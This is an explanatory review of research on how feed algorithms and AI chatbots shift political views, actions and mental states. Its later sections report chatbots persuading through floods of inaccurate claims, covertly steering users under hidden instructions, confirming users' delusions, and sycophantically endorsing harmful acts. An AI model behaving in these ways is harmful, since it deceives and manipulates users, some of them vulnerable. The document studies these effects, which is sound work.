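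In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. They ran the experiment without X's cooperation. About a quarter of the users had been using the chronological feed before, so the experiment tested switching the algorithm on as well as off.

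Switching on the algorithmic feed moved users' opinions to the right. Compared with users who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. An index of all the questions on policy and current news moved by 0.12 standard deviations, which is small by the usual conventions. Republicans and independents appear to account for the shift, as Democrats' views hardly changed. Party identification and hostility between the parties didn't change.

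Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. That part of the experiment had three times as many people, so a small sample doesn't explain the difference. Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain it. The algorithm showed users more posts from conservative activists, and some users began to follow those activists. If they later return to a chronological feed, they still see the activists' posts. However, the people who had originally chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the survey didn't capture, which could explain part of the asymmetry.

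*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a third experiment, which changed users' exposure to specific posts instead of switching the whole algorithm on or off. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension for the study. A language model identified political posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. After three days without changes, the extension spent a week moving such posts down the feed for some users and adding more of them for others.

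The preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* measured users' feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Users who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 points warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare this with about three years of change in American public opinion. The estimates are imprecise enough that either effect could be close to zero or more than 4 points. The final survey took place the day after the experiment, so the study can't show how long the change lasted. The altered feeds also affected how angry users felt while reading, but these differences were gone by the final survey.

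When the researchers asked participants whether the extension had affected their experience, 74% said it had not. The order of a feed can therefore influence people without their being able to report it.

### Why some experiments found a shift and others did not

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length | Opinions on issues | Feelings about the other party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Algorithm off (Facebook, Instagram) | 3 months | No detectable change | No detectable change |
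| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm on (X) | 7 weeks | More conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations | No detectable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm off (X) | 7 weeks | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts (X) | 1 week | Not measured | 2.1 points warmer |
| Piccardi and colleagues | More hostile posts (X) | 1 week | Not measured | 2.5 points colder |

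The length of the experiments alone can't explain their different results, because the longest found no shift in attitudes and the shortest found one, but it may still matter for some outcomes. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers on the 2026 study works, suggests that opinions on current issues change within weeks while political identities may take much longer. Even three months is short compared with the years most users had spent on algorithmic feeds. If those years had lasting effects, a chronological feed would not quickly undo them.

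The change the researchers made to the feed probably matters more. When Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts down, users saw 91% fewer of them than the control group did. Switching to a chronological feed removes some divisive posts but leaves others, including those from accounts the user follows. The results from Piccardi and colleagues and the earlier research on Meta's platforms can both be true, although Science Media Centre Spain (2025) presents the new experiment as contradicting the earlier work. Hostile posts may make people more hostile even if turning off a whole algorithm doesn't make them less hostile.

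The platforms also differ. X attracts people who want political news, and its algorithm favoured conservative posts in 2023. An algorithm that promoted both sides equally might polarise people without moving the average opinion. Platforms can also change their algorithms without telling researchers, so even a sound result may soon be out of date.

### What experiments on individuals miss

All of these feed experiments changed what a few thousand scattered people saw, while the people around them kept their usual feeds. When a company changes its algorithm, it changes everyone's feed, and people then influence one another.

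Suppose a new algorithm makes each user 2 points colder towards the other party, and that each user also moves by half of the average shift among their friends. In a small experiment, almost none of a participant's friends have the new algorithm, so the researchers measure a shift of about 2 points. If everyone gets it, the shift x satisfies

x = 2 + 0.5x, which gives x = 4.

The experiment would therefore find half of the full effect. The one-half figure is invented, and nobody has measured the real figure for political feeds. Influence between people can also work in the opposite direction, for example if one side's anger makes its opponents organise or puts off moderates. The experiment would then overstate the full effect.

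In the Rwandan data, looking only at reception within each village would have missed almost three quarters of the militia violence that Yanagizawa-Drott attributes to the broadcasts. Bond and colleagues could estimate effects on friends because Facebook had a map of its users' friendships and enough users to detect tiny differences. Independent researchers with a browser extension don't have that map or that many users.

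Experiments on individuals also don't measure how the people who write posts would respond. If a platform demoted hostile posts for everyone, politicians and activists would reach fewer people with such posts and might write fewer of them. They might write more if the platform promoted hostile posts instead. An experiment that changes the feeds of 1,256 readers can't detect these responses, because it gives writers almost no reason to change what they post.

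### What carries over to chatbots

The largest chatbots reach even more people than the voting message did, so small effects could add up in the same way. The effects may also be very uneven. Danning cites research on Nazi radio by Adena and colleagues (2015), who found that antisemitic propaganda led to more denunciations of Jews in areas with a history of antisemitism, but fewer where antisemitism had historically been low. If chatbots work similarly, an average across all users could hide a large effect on a few who were already inclined to act.

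People can also pass on what a chatbot tells them, much as the man on the roof relayed what he heard on the radio. A convinced user may persuade a spouse or a group of friends who have never used the chatbot. A study that follows only users would miss these people.

Other parts of the evidence apply poorly to chatbots. RTLM's listeners knew that the government backed the station, so they also learned from each broadcast what the authorities would allow. A chatbot's answers usually carry no such signal. X's algorithm had a lasting effect partly because users followed new accounts. Chatbots have no list of followed accounts, although some can draw on earlier conversations. People can also converse with a chatbot, which they can't do with radio or a feed, and only experiments with chatbots can show how much difference that makes.

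The radio studies suggest a way to study chatbots outside the laboratory. Danning argues that comparing times when a medium is more or less available is more reliable than comparing places, because people can walk to a place with better reception but can't move to another day. Chatbots have outages, and their operators release new versions on known dates. Researchers could compare what people do just before and just after an outage or release, if they can find out who was using the chatbot.

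## How far do AI chatbots change people's views and actions?

A chatbot instructed to change someone's mind on a political question usually shifts their view somewhat. In experiments, participants move by an average of several points on a 100-point scale within about ten minutes, and some sign a petition or give money. But when a researcher hid the persuasion inside eight weeks of ordinary chatbot use, people's views barely changed. Both results can be right, because the short experiments pay people to discuss a subject chosen for them.

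### Short conversations about politics

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The model argued for a set position. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the later ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes.

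The models moved average agreement by 8.3 points when told only to be as persuasive as possible. That average could come from a few people moving a long way or from many moving slightly, so it doesn't mean that 8.3% of people changed sides.

Some participants instead read a 200-word message that a model had written. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than the message, and one with the larger GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. This may be partly because a nine-minute conversation contains far more argument than a 200-word message.

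A model's size mattered less than how its developers had trained and instructed it. Ten times as much computing power in the initial training was associated with only 1.6 extra points. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points. In another test, a model small enough to run on a laptop drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, chose the reply most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o. A campaign or a company therefore doesn't need the most advanced model to persuade people.

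In an election study published in *Nature* in December 2025, more than 2,000 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports that the pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters just over two points towards him.

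The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where opposition supporters moved by up to 10 points before the 2025 elections. David Rand, one of the senior researchers, says in Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) that about one in 10 respondents in those countries changed how they said they would vote, compared with one in 25 in the United States. He also points out that people may not vote the way they say they will.

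Comparisons with advertising need care because people usually spend much longer with the chatbot. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) and *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a conversation could last up to 500 seconds, while the videos of human advocates lasted a minute at most. The chatbot's advantage per minute would be smaller, though few people would watch the same advertisement for eight minutes.

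### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the four experiments that Clark's newsletter describes. The researchers recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy questions themselves, spent about eight paid hours each on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved participants by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved participants by 4.6 points more. The AI systems also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. Of the participants who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking with a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

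The AI systems won largely because they could write more, and faster. Their replies averaged 294 words and began to arrive in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. The researchers then limited an AI to roughly human speed and length, and gave the debaters eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI that had beaten them. Under these conditions, the two sides tied. An AI's advantage might therefore be smaller where nobody can give 300-word replies, such as on a doorstep or in a group chat.

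### Claims that persuade whether or not they are true

The AI systems used the extra words to make factual claims. In the 2025 experiments, telling the models to supply facts and evidence raised their effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, more than telling them to use stories or appeal to the participant's moral values. With this instruction, the newer GPT-4o made over 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 with the others. In the contest with the debaters, the AI systems made about 37 claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when the researchers slowed them down.

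Models can persuade with false claims too. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In the debater study, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt their partner had lied or made things up.

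This makes it harder to separate persuasion from manipulation. Hardly anyone could check 37 claims during a 14-minute conversation, even though a list of false statistics looks like reasons they could inspect. A model that persuades people by making more claims than they can check is bypassing their judgement.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. Models that were allowed to lie could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants reported more trust in AI after conversations that promoted a conspiracy. However, arguments against a theory produced more of the very large changes in belief. They also strongly affected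 what people wrote in mock social media posts, whereas arguments for a theory had little effect on the posts.

Chatbots' ability to change people's views can also correct false beliefs soon after they appear. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes two experiments with 1,514 American adults who held conspiracy beliefs about the 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life or the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. The researchers began within days or weeks of each attack and found that a chatbot could counter such beliefs even while investigators knew little.

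### From opinions to actions

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, measured both what people thought and what they did after talking with an AI. They recruited 14,779 British adults and assigned each one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. After a conversation of about seven minutes, participants could go to a separate website and sign with their name and email address. Those the AI tried to persuade were more likely to sign than those who chatted with an AI about something neutral, by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 points in the second. In the first study they also donated 8 pence more to the organisation behind the petition.

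The strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Of eight strategies, supplying facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. It still raised the signing rate by 16 points, compared with 24 for a combination of all the strategies. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing increased mainly among people who already supported it.

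A chatbot can therefore move someone to act without changing what they believe. If a chatbot persuades a user who already resents his employer to act on that resentment, a study that measures only opinions would miss it. Such users may matter more for judging harm than those whose views change, since a person who already holds a view needs less persuasion to act on it.

The debater study also tested fundraising, with canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

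Signing a petition and giving away part of a £1 bonus are small acts that most people approve of. Chatbots might have far less effect on acts that require sacrifice or bring shame, such as leaving a marriage or hurting someone. No ethics committee would allow the experiment that could settle this.

### Moral judgements

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied 53 people recruited through the University of Hong Kong, most of them in their early twenties. The participants used a nine-point scale to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to change their judgement, and four with a chatbot that kept to neutral subjects.

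The chatbot argued for leniency when a person's first rating was above five and for severity when it was below five. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for severity, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7, but only 26 people had given ratings low enough to be in this comparison.

A weakness of this design is that the chatbot pushed each rating in the direction it would probably have drifted anyway, because people who give an extreme rating tend to give a more moderate one the next time. Ratings in the neutral condition didn't change on average, but some started high and others low, so their drifts could have cancelled out. Teng and colleagues report further checks that ruled out drift as the explanation. They also say that the effects grew over the two weeks, although the difference between the immediate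 and later ratings was not statistically significant.

The paper concludes that participants were unaware of the attempt to influence them, because they rated both chatbots equally likeable and convincing. This is indirect evidence, since people can notice that a chatbot is trying to persuade them and still like it. A larger experiment that randomly assigned the direction of the argument would be much more informative.

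### How long the effects last

Most of the measured change in political opinions fades within months.

| Experiment | Follow-up | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with GPT-4o on British political issues (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 1 month | 36–42% of the effect |
| US election study (Rand, in Vanguard) | 1 month | About a third of the effect |
| AI in the debater and canvasser experiments (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 5–10 months | 1.9 of 12.9 points |
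| Human persuaders in the same experiments | 5–10 months | 0.4 of 7.3 points, too little to detect |
| Donations to Save the Children, AI and canvassers | About 4.5 months | No detectable effect on a new donation decision |

The effect seems to fade more slowly over time. If it lost 60% of its remaining size every month, about 0.01% would be left after ten months. In the debater study, about a seventh of the AI systems' effect remained after a median of ten months, so some of the change may be long-lasting. But the two studies used different models and issues, and the margin of error around the 1.9 points runs from 0.4 to 3.3.

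After one conversation with a persuasive chatbot, a person's views may return to roughly where they started, but daily conversations could restore the effect as it fades. Testing this requires an experiment that lasts for weeks and lets people use the chatbot as they normally would.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment of this kind. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot and served as the counterfactual baseline. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

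Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's views are spread). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the covert shift is equivalent to 1 percentage point and the open one to 21.

The smaller effect is hard to distinguish from zero. If the groups were about equal in size and Kalla compared them without adjusting for people's earlier answers, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.04. Adjusting would make the estimate more precise, but even without it, the margin of error would extend only to about 0.12, a third of the effect of the open conversation. So the experiment is good evidence against a large effect of covert persuasion on this issue.

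Kalla argues that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Researchers choose the topic and pay participants, but a person at home who wants help with a spreadsheet won't sit through ten minutes on tax policy first.

This result doesn't show that covert persuasion is weak when it happens, because the chatbot could argue only with people who raised the subject. If one person in ten did so and their attitudes moved by 0.34, the average over the whole group would be 0.034, which is what Kalla measured. Covert persuasion would then have been nearly as strong as open persuasion among the people who encountered it. The open conversation also came at the end, when its effect was presumably fresh, while any effect the covert chatbot had in the first week had seven weeks to fade.

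A single economic policy also can't represent everything people discuss with chatbots. Many users may never raise it, but they do ask about health, relationships and what to buy. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book either with a search engine or by talking with a language model, without telling them that some of the books were being promoted. The models steered people's choices, and detection could be below 10%. Here the user had asked for advice on the subject on which the model was biased, so the model had an immediate opportunity to influence them.

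Kalla's chatbot also argued against what people already believed, so we can't infer from the result what happens when a chatbot agrees with users and makes them more certain. The result also concerns attitudes rather than actions. Other field evidence on covert persuasion is scarce. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the tactics of undisclosed AI accounts in an earlier experiment on the discussion site Reddit, but that experiment ended early after it became controversial.

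### Reach, engagement, effect and durability

One way to reconcile the strong results in short experiments with the weak result in ordinary use is to treat a message's lasting influence as a product of four numbers:

people reached × share who engage × effect per conversation × share of the effect that lasts.

Survey experiments measure the third number and sometimes the fourth. They pay people to take part, which fixes the second at nearly 100%. If that share is tiny in ordinary life, even a very persuasive chatbot will change few minds.

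Campaign texting in the 2026 US midterm elections provides realistic figures. A Democratic consulting firm told CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* that it had sent over 3 million messages through AI chatbots, which led to over 35,000 conversations. Suppose that each message went to a different voter, that one in 25 of those who talked changed their intended vote, as in the US election study, and that a third of the changes lasted a month. The campaign would then have gained

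3,000,000 × 35,000/3,000,000 × 1/25 × 1/3 ≈ 470 votes.

If everyone who received a message had talked with the chatbot, the result would have been 40,000. Making the chatbot twice as persuasive would add only another 470, so the campaign would gain more by getting more people to reply.

This estimate is rough. Some voters probably received several messages, and many of the conversations may have been brief. The people who reply to a campaign could be unusually easy to persuade, or they could be firm supporters who would have voted for the candidate anyway. A chatbot might still persuade those supporters to turn out or donate, and the petition experiments suggest that chatbots are good at this.

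The low reply rate fits Simon's point about attention. Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point in their discussion of the debater study, noting that people's exposure to digital content varies far more than its persuasiveness, and that it would be hard to get 14 minutes of sustained attention from someone without paying them. Voters may also resent attempts to persuade them with AI. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026), a survey experiment with 1,800 people in the United States and Britain, found that people judged campaigns more harshly both for trying to persuade and for using AI.

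The operator of a popular chatbot has an easier task than a campaign because it already has high reach and engagement: users open the conversation themselves and come back the next day. Its main limit is how often users raise the subject it wants to influence, which may explain Kalla's result. This limit would matter much less for an operator that wanted to sell products, or for a slant, intended or not, that ran through answers on every subject.

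### The midterms and foreign campaigns

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI were as persuasive outside experiments as inside them, its effects should be visible by now. He says that in one campaign, only 1.7% of targeted voters replied to a texting chatbot, and 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. That is roughly two or three of every thousand voters targeted. He calls experimental conditions "easy-mode persuasion", because participants have volunteered their attention and tend to trust the AI by default.

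Tadepalli also looks at the election as a whole. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted nearly 300 AI-generated advertisements backed by more than $187 million, up from about $50,000 in 2024, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. Republicans sponsored most of them, yet the Democrats won by a landslide. He reasons that effective AI messages would have caused a late swing to the Republicans that the polls partly missed. Instead, the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

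The low reply rates are useful evidence, but the election result and the polling error can't isolate the effect of AI messages. No one knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements. If the advertisements gained them 1 point that the polls missed, but the polls also underestimated Democratic turnout by 5 points, the total error would be the same 4 points in the Democrats' favour, even though the advertisements had worked. If the advertisements had changed minds earlier in the campaign, the polls would already have included the change, so it wouldn't appear as a polling error.

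Parties also choose where to spend. If they put most of their money into races they are in danger of losing, heavy advertising will coincide with defeats even if it helps. A campaign could measure the effect of its AI messages better by choosing at random which areas receive them and comparing the votes there with those in similar areas that don't.

Most of the $187 million paid for videos. CNA reports that many showed scenes too absurd to believe, and that voters may have seen them as manipulative. The videos' effect on voters could show whether AI can produce effective advertisements, but not whether it can persuade someone who argues back.

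Foreign influence operations have also struggled to find an audience. In Tadepalli's summary of OpenAI's first report on operations that used ChatGPT, none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads. Some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. According to CNA, the analysis firm Graphika found before the midterms that three China-linked groups of accounts on X drew most of their attention from within their own circles.

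Such reports cover only operations that somebody has discovered. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian told CNA that some attempts to sway the midterms may come to light much later, and that targets have reasons to keep quiet. OpenAI can see what operators do with its own models, but not what they do with models they run on their own computers. The evidence is therefore convincing for crude operations that post to strangers, but much less so for patient ones that befriend a few people in private messages.

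### Warnings, labels and accuracy

Governments are considering requiring companies to label text written by AI, but labels seem to do little to reduce the text's influence. Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work* describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments on subjects such as drug imports. Some were told that an expert AI had written the text, some were told that a human expert had, and others were told nothing about the author. More than 90% of those who saw a label believed it, but support for the policies rose by nearly 10 points whichever label they saw.

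Labels on sponsored books didn't help much in the study by Salvi and colleagues either. Disclosing that an AI aims to persuade also seems insufficient. In *Just the Facts* (2026), telling some participants in advance that an AI would try to change their minds about a conspiracy theory did not detectably weaken the AI's effect, whereas removing the facts from its arguments did.

Some evidence suggests that a fuller warning works better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) randomly assigned people to see a general warning or no warning before a conversation of at least three exchanges with a model that tried to shift their views. One of its studies added a third group, which also learned about the model's specific motives. As the title indicates, the intervention offered some protection. By contrast, Teng and colleagues cite research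 in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even after explicit warnings about the bias.

The difference may arise because a label gives people no reason to doubt what they read. Knowing that an AI wrote an argument about drug imports doesn't make the argument worse, and many people may regard the AI as a neutral expert. A warning can give them a reason for suspicion, but it may make them equally suspicious of accurate answers, including those that would have led them to stop believing a conspiracy theory.

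Operators can protect users without relying on them to be suspicious. When Costello and colleagues told models to provide only accurate information, the models became far less effective at promoting conspiracies, while GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. Later conversations that corrected the false claims also reversed the damage. An accuracy rule applies to every user, including those who would ignore a warning. But it depends on the operator wanting its model to be accurate, and it can't stop a model from selecting only the true facts that favour one side.

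## Do rare harms add up across a billion users?

If a chatbot with 1.2 billion users harmed one in every thousand, it would harm 1.2 million people. These harms add up without any coordination, and an experiment with a few thousand participants could easily miss them. OpenAI and Anthropic have each estimated how often worrying conversations occur. Their estimates imply that very large numbers of people have them, but neither company has shown how many of those people are worse off because of the chatbot.

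### Signs of distress in ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis (losing touch with reality) or mania (abnormally high energy, often with grandiose ideas). About 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

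The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts the first two rates into 560,000 and 1.2 million people, which implies 800 million weekly users. With 1.2 billion users, the same rates would give 840,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.8 million in each of the other groups. The groups overlap, so adding these numbers would count some people more than once.

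These seem to be the most recent rates OpenAI has published. Its later announcements are mostly about how well its models respond. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, OpenAI claims that newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. OpenAI's first report on teenagers, covered in The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* in October 2026, was about how they use ChatGPT.

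The rates are sensitive to errors in detection. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. Suppose that 0.05% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the software detects 80% of them, or 0.04% of all users. If it also wrongly flagged three in every 10,000 other users, it would flag about 0.07% of all users, and over two fifths of those flags would be false alarms.

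A weekly rate also doesn't show how many people are affected in a year. The annual share would be 0.07% if the same people showed signs every week, but 3.6%, or about 44 million of 1.2 billion users, if they were different people each week.

The most important limitation is that OpenAI counted users who showed signs of distress, regardless of how ChatGPT replied. A user whom ChatGPT encouraged to call a crisis line counts the same as one whose delusion it endorsed.

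### Distorted beliefs in Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined both the model's behaviour and the user's state in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from about a week in December 2025. They define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Neither a change in behaviour nor the loss of a skill, such as navigating by the stars, counts by itself.

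The researchers could rarely tell someone's values or what they did next from a transcript, so they mainly rated the potential for these outcomes as none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs, failing to correct a mistaken statistic is mild, validating a questionable belief is moderate, and confirming a delusion or supplying fabricated information is severe.

To protect users' privacy, the researchers used Anthropic's own models to rate conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. In tests, the first step kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, and over 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's. Being within one level is a lenient standard, because a rater that always answered "mild" would meet it for every human rating except "severe", the category that matters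 most here.

Severe potential to distort users' beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Claude usually contributed by agreeing with the user rather than by inventing falsehoods. Some users believed that relatives or intelligence services were stalking them, and Claude treated ordinary technical glitches and coincidences as proof, using words like "CONFIRMED". These conversations tended to escalate, as the user built on each confirmation with a larger claim.

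The researchers found signs of actual belief distortion in 0.048% of conversations, or about one in 2,100. In these, the user appeared to adopt a false belief and sometimes acted on it, for example by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. The researchers also looked for actual distortion in conversations with moderate potential for it, so dividing 0.048 by 0.076 does not give the share of severe cases that led to actual distortion.

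Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual distortion are probably too low, since people may never tell the chatbot what they did. But 0.048% could also overestimate the harm Claude caused, because some of these users might have come to believe the same things without it. The first step also removed the conversations of users who showed malicious intent, so the rates don't measure how often Claude encouraged someone who already meant to hurt others.

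| Estimate | Rate | Number at an assumed scale |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users | 840,000 of 1.2 billion people |
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users | 1.8 million of 1.2 billion people |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users | 1.8 million of 1.2 billion people |
| Severe potential for distorted beliefs | 0.076% of Claude conversations | 76,000 of 100 million conversations |
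| Signs of actually distorted beliefs | 0.048% of Claude conversations | 48,000 of 100 million conversations |

The 0.07% figure is a share of people and the 0.076% figure is a share of conversations, so their similarity is a coincidence. Sharma and colleagues assume 100 million conversations a day to illustrate the scale for a large chatbot. They expect the rates to differ between companies, because the models behave differently and attract different users.

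### Users who defer to the model, and like it

About one Claude conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis. Far fewer users treated Claude as an authority over them. Most of these users treated it as an expert or mentor, but some called it "Master", asked permission for everyday decisions and said it knew better than they did. Among conversations with at least moderate potential for harm, signs of actual harm were more common when users gave Claude more authority.

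Users who also report back for further orders come close to being under directed control, like the man whom a chatbot coaches through a plan every evening. But the category is imprecise, because it also includes users who made Claude call *them* "Master" and some code with comments such as "Problem solved, my master".

In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those with signs that the user's beliefs had actually been distorted. People who have adopted a false belief don't know it is false, so they have no reason to complain. Approval was well below average when users had acted against their own values, often by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it.

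Each rating covers a whole conversation, so it doesn't show whether the user would have preferred a more critical answer. To see what training might reward, the researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited harmful deference and generated 32 answers to each. They selected answers using a model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless ones. The selected answers were about as likely to encourage deference as the rest. Training on these preferences might not make the problem much worse, but it wouldn't remove it.

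### From a rate to the harm a chatbot causes

The harm attributable to a chatbot depends on the difference between two rates:

extra cases = number of users × (rate among users − rate among the same people without the chatbot).

The second rate is the counterfactual baseline, the share of users who would have had an episode without the chatbot. Suppose that 0.07% of 1.2 billion users have a psychotic or manic episode in a given week. If the baseline is 0.06%, the chatbot accounts for 120,000 extra cases. If it is 0.07%, the chatbot's net effect is zero, and if it is 0.08%, the chatbot has prevented 120,000 cases. OpenAI's estimate is compatible with all three baselines.

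People can be harmed even when the net effect is zero. The chatbot might have made 50,000 people ill and kept another 50,000 well. The operator would still have good reason to find out what went wrong for the first group, since helping one person doesn't make up for harming another.

A chatbot can also make distress more visible without making it more common. A man who would never tell his doctor about his suicidal thoughts may type them into ChatGPT. He then appears in OpenAI's figures, even though he had those thoughts before he opened the app.

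People may turn to chatbots when they are already in distress, so comparing users with non-users won't reveal the baseline. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, cites a panel of over 1,000 people aged 13 to 21, in which 13.1% consulted AI for mental health advice, rising to 22.2% among those aged 18 to 21. If people with mental illness are especially likely to use chatbots, illness will be more common among users even if the chatbots do no harm.

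Medical records give only an uncertain count of these harms. In a Danish study, researchers screened the records of nearly 54,000 patients and found cases in which chatbots appeared to have made delusions worse, according to NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns* (2026). PsyPost's *AI and mental health* explains that these patients might have deteriorated anyway, which would make the count too high. Doctors also don't routinely ask about chatbots, which would make it too low. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) reviewed records from an American medical centre in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*. Dolan (2026) reports in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* that they linked chatbots to worse psychotic symptoms in a small fraction of mental health patients.

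### Sycophancy compared with what?

Experiments can supply a baseline, but researchers have to choose it. The best-known experiments on flattering chatbots appear in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). The researchers first gave 11 language models thousands of requests for personal advice, along with 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed what the user had done 49% more often than humans did. They also endorsed 47% of a separate set of harmful actions, including forging a supervisor's signature.

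The 49% seems to be a difference in percentage points. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) explains that it covers both the advice questions and the Reddit posts. The human endorsement rate on the Reddit posts was zero because the researchers had selected only posts where readers had condemned the poster. The models sided with those posters 51% of the time, about as often as a model choosing at random would have. The advice questions are better evidence of a bias towards the user, because humans endorsed 39% of those actions and the models endorsed far more.

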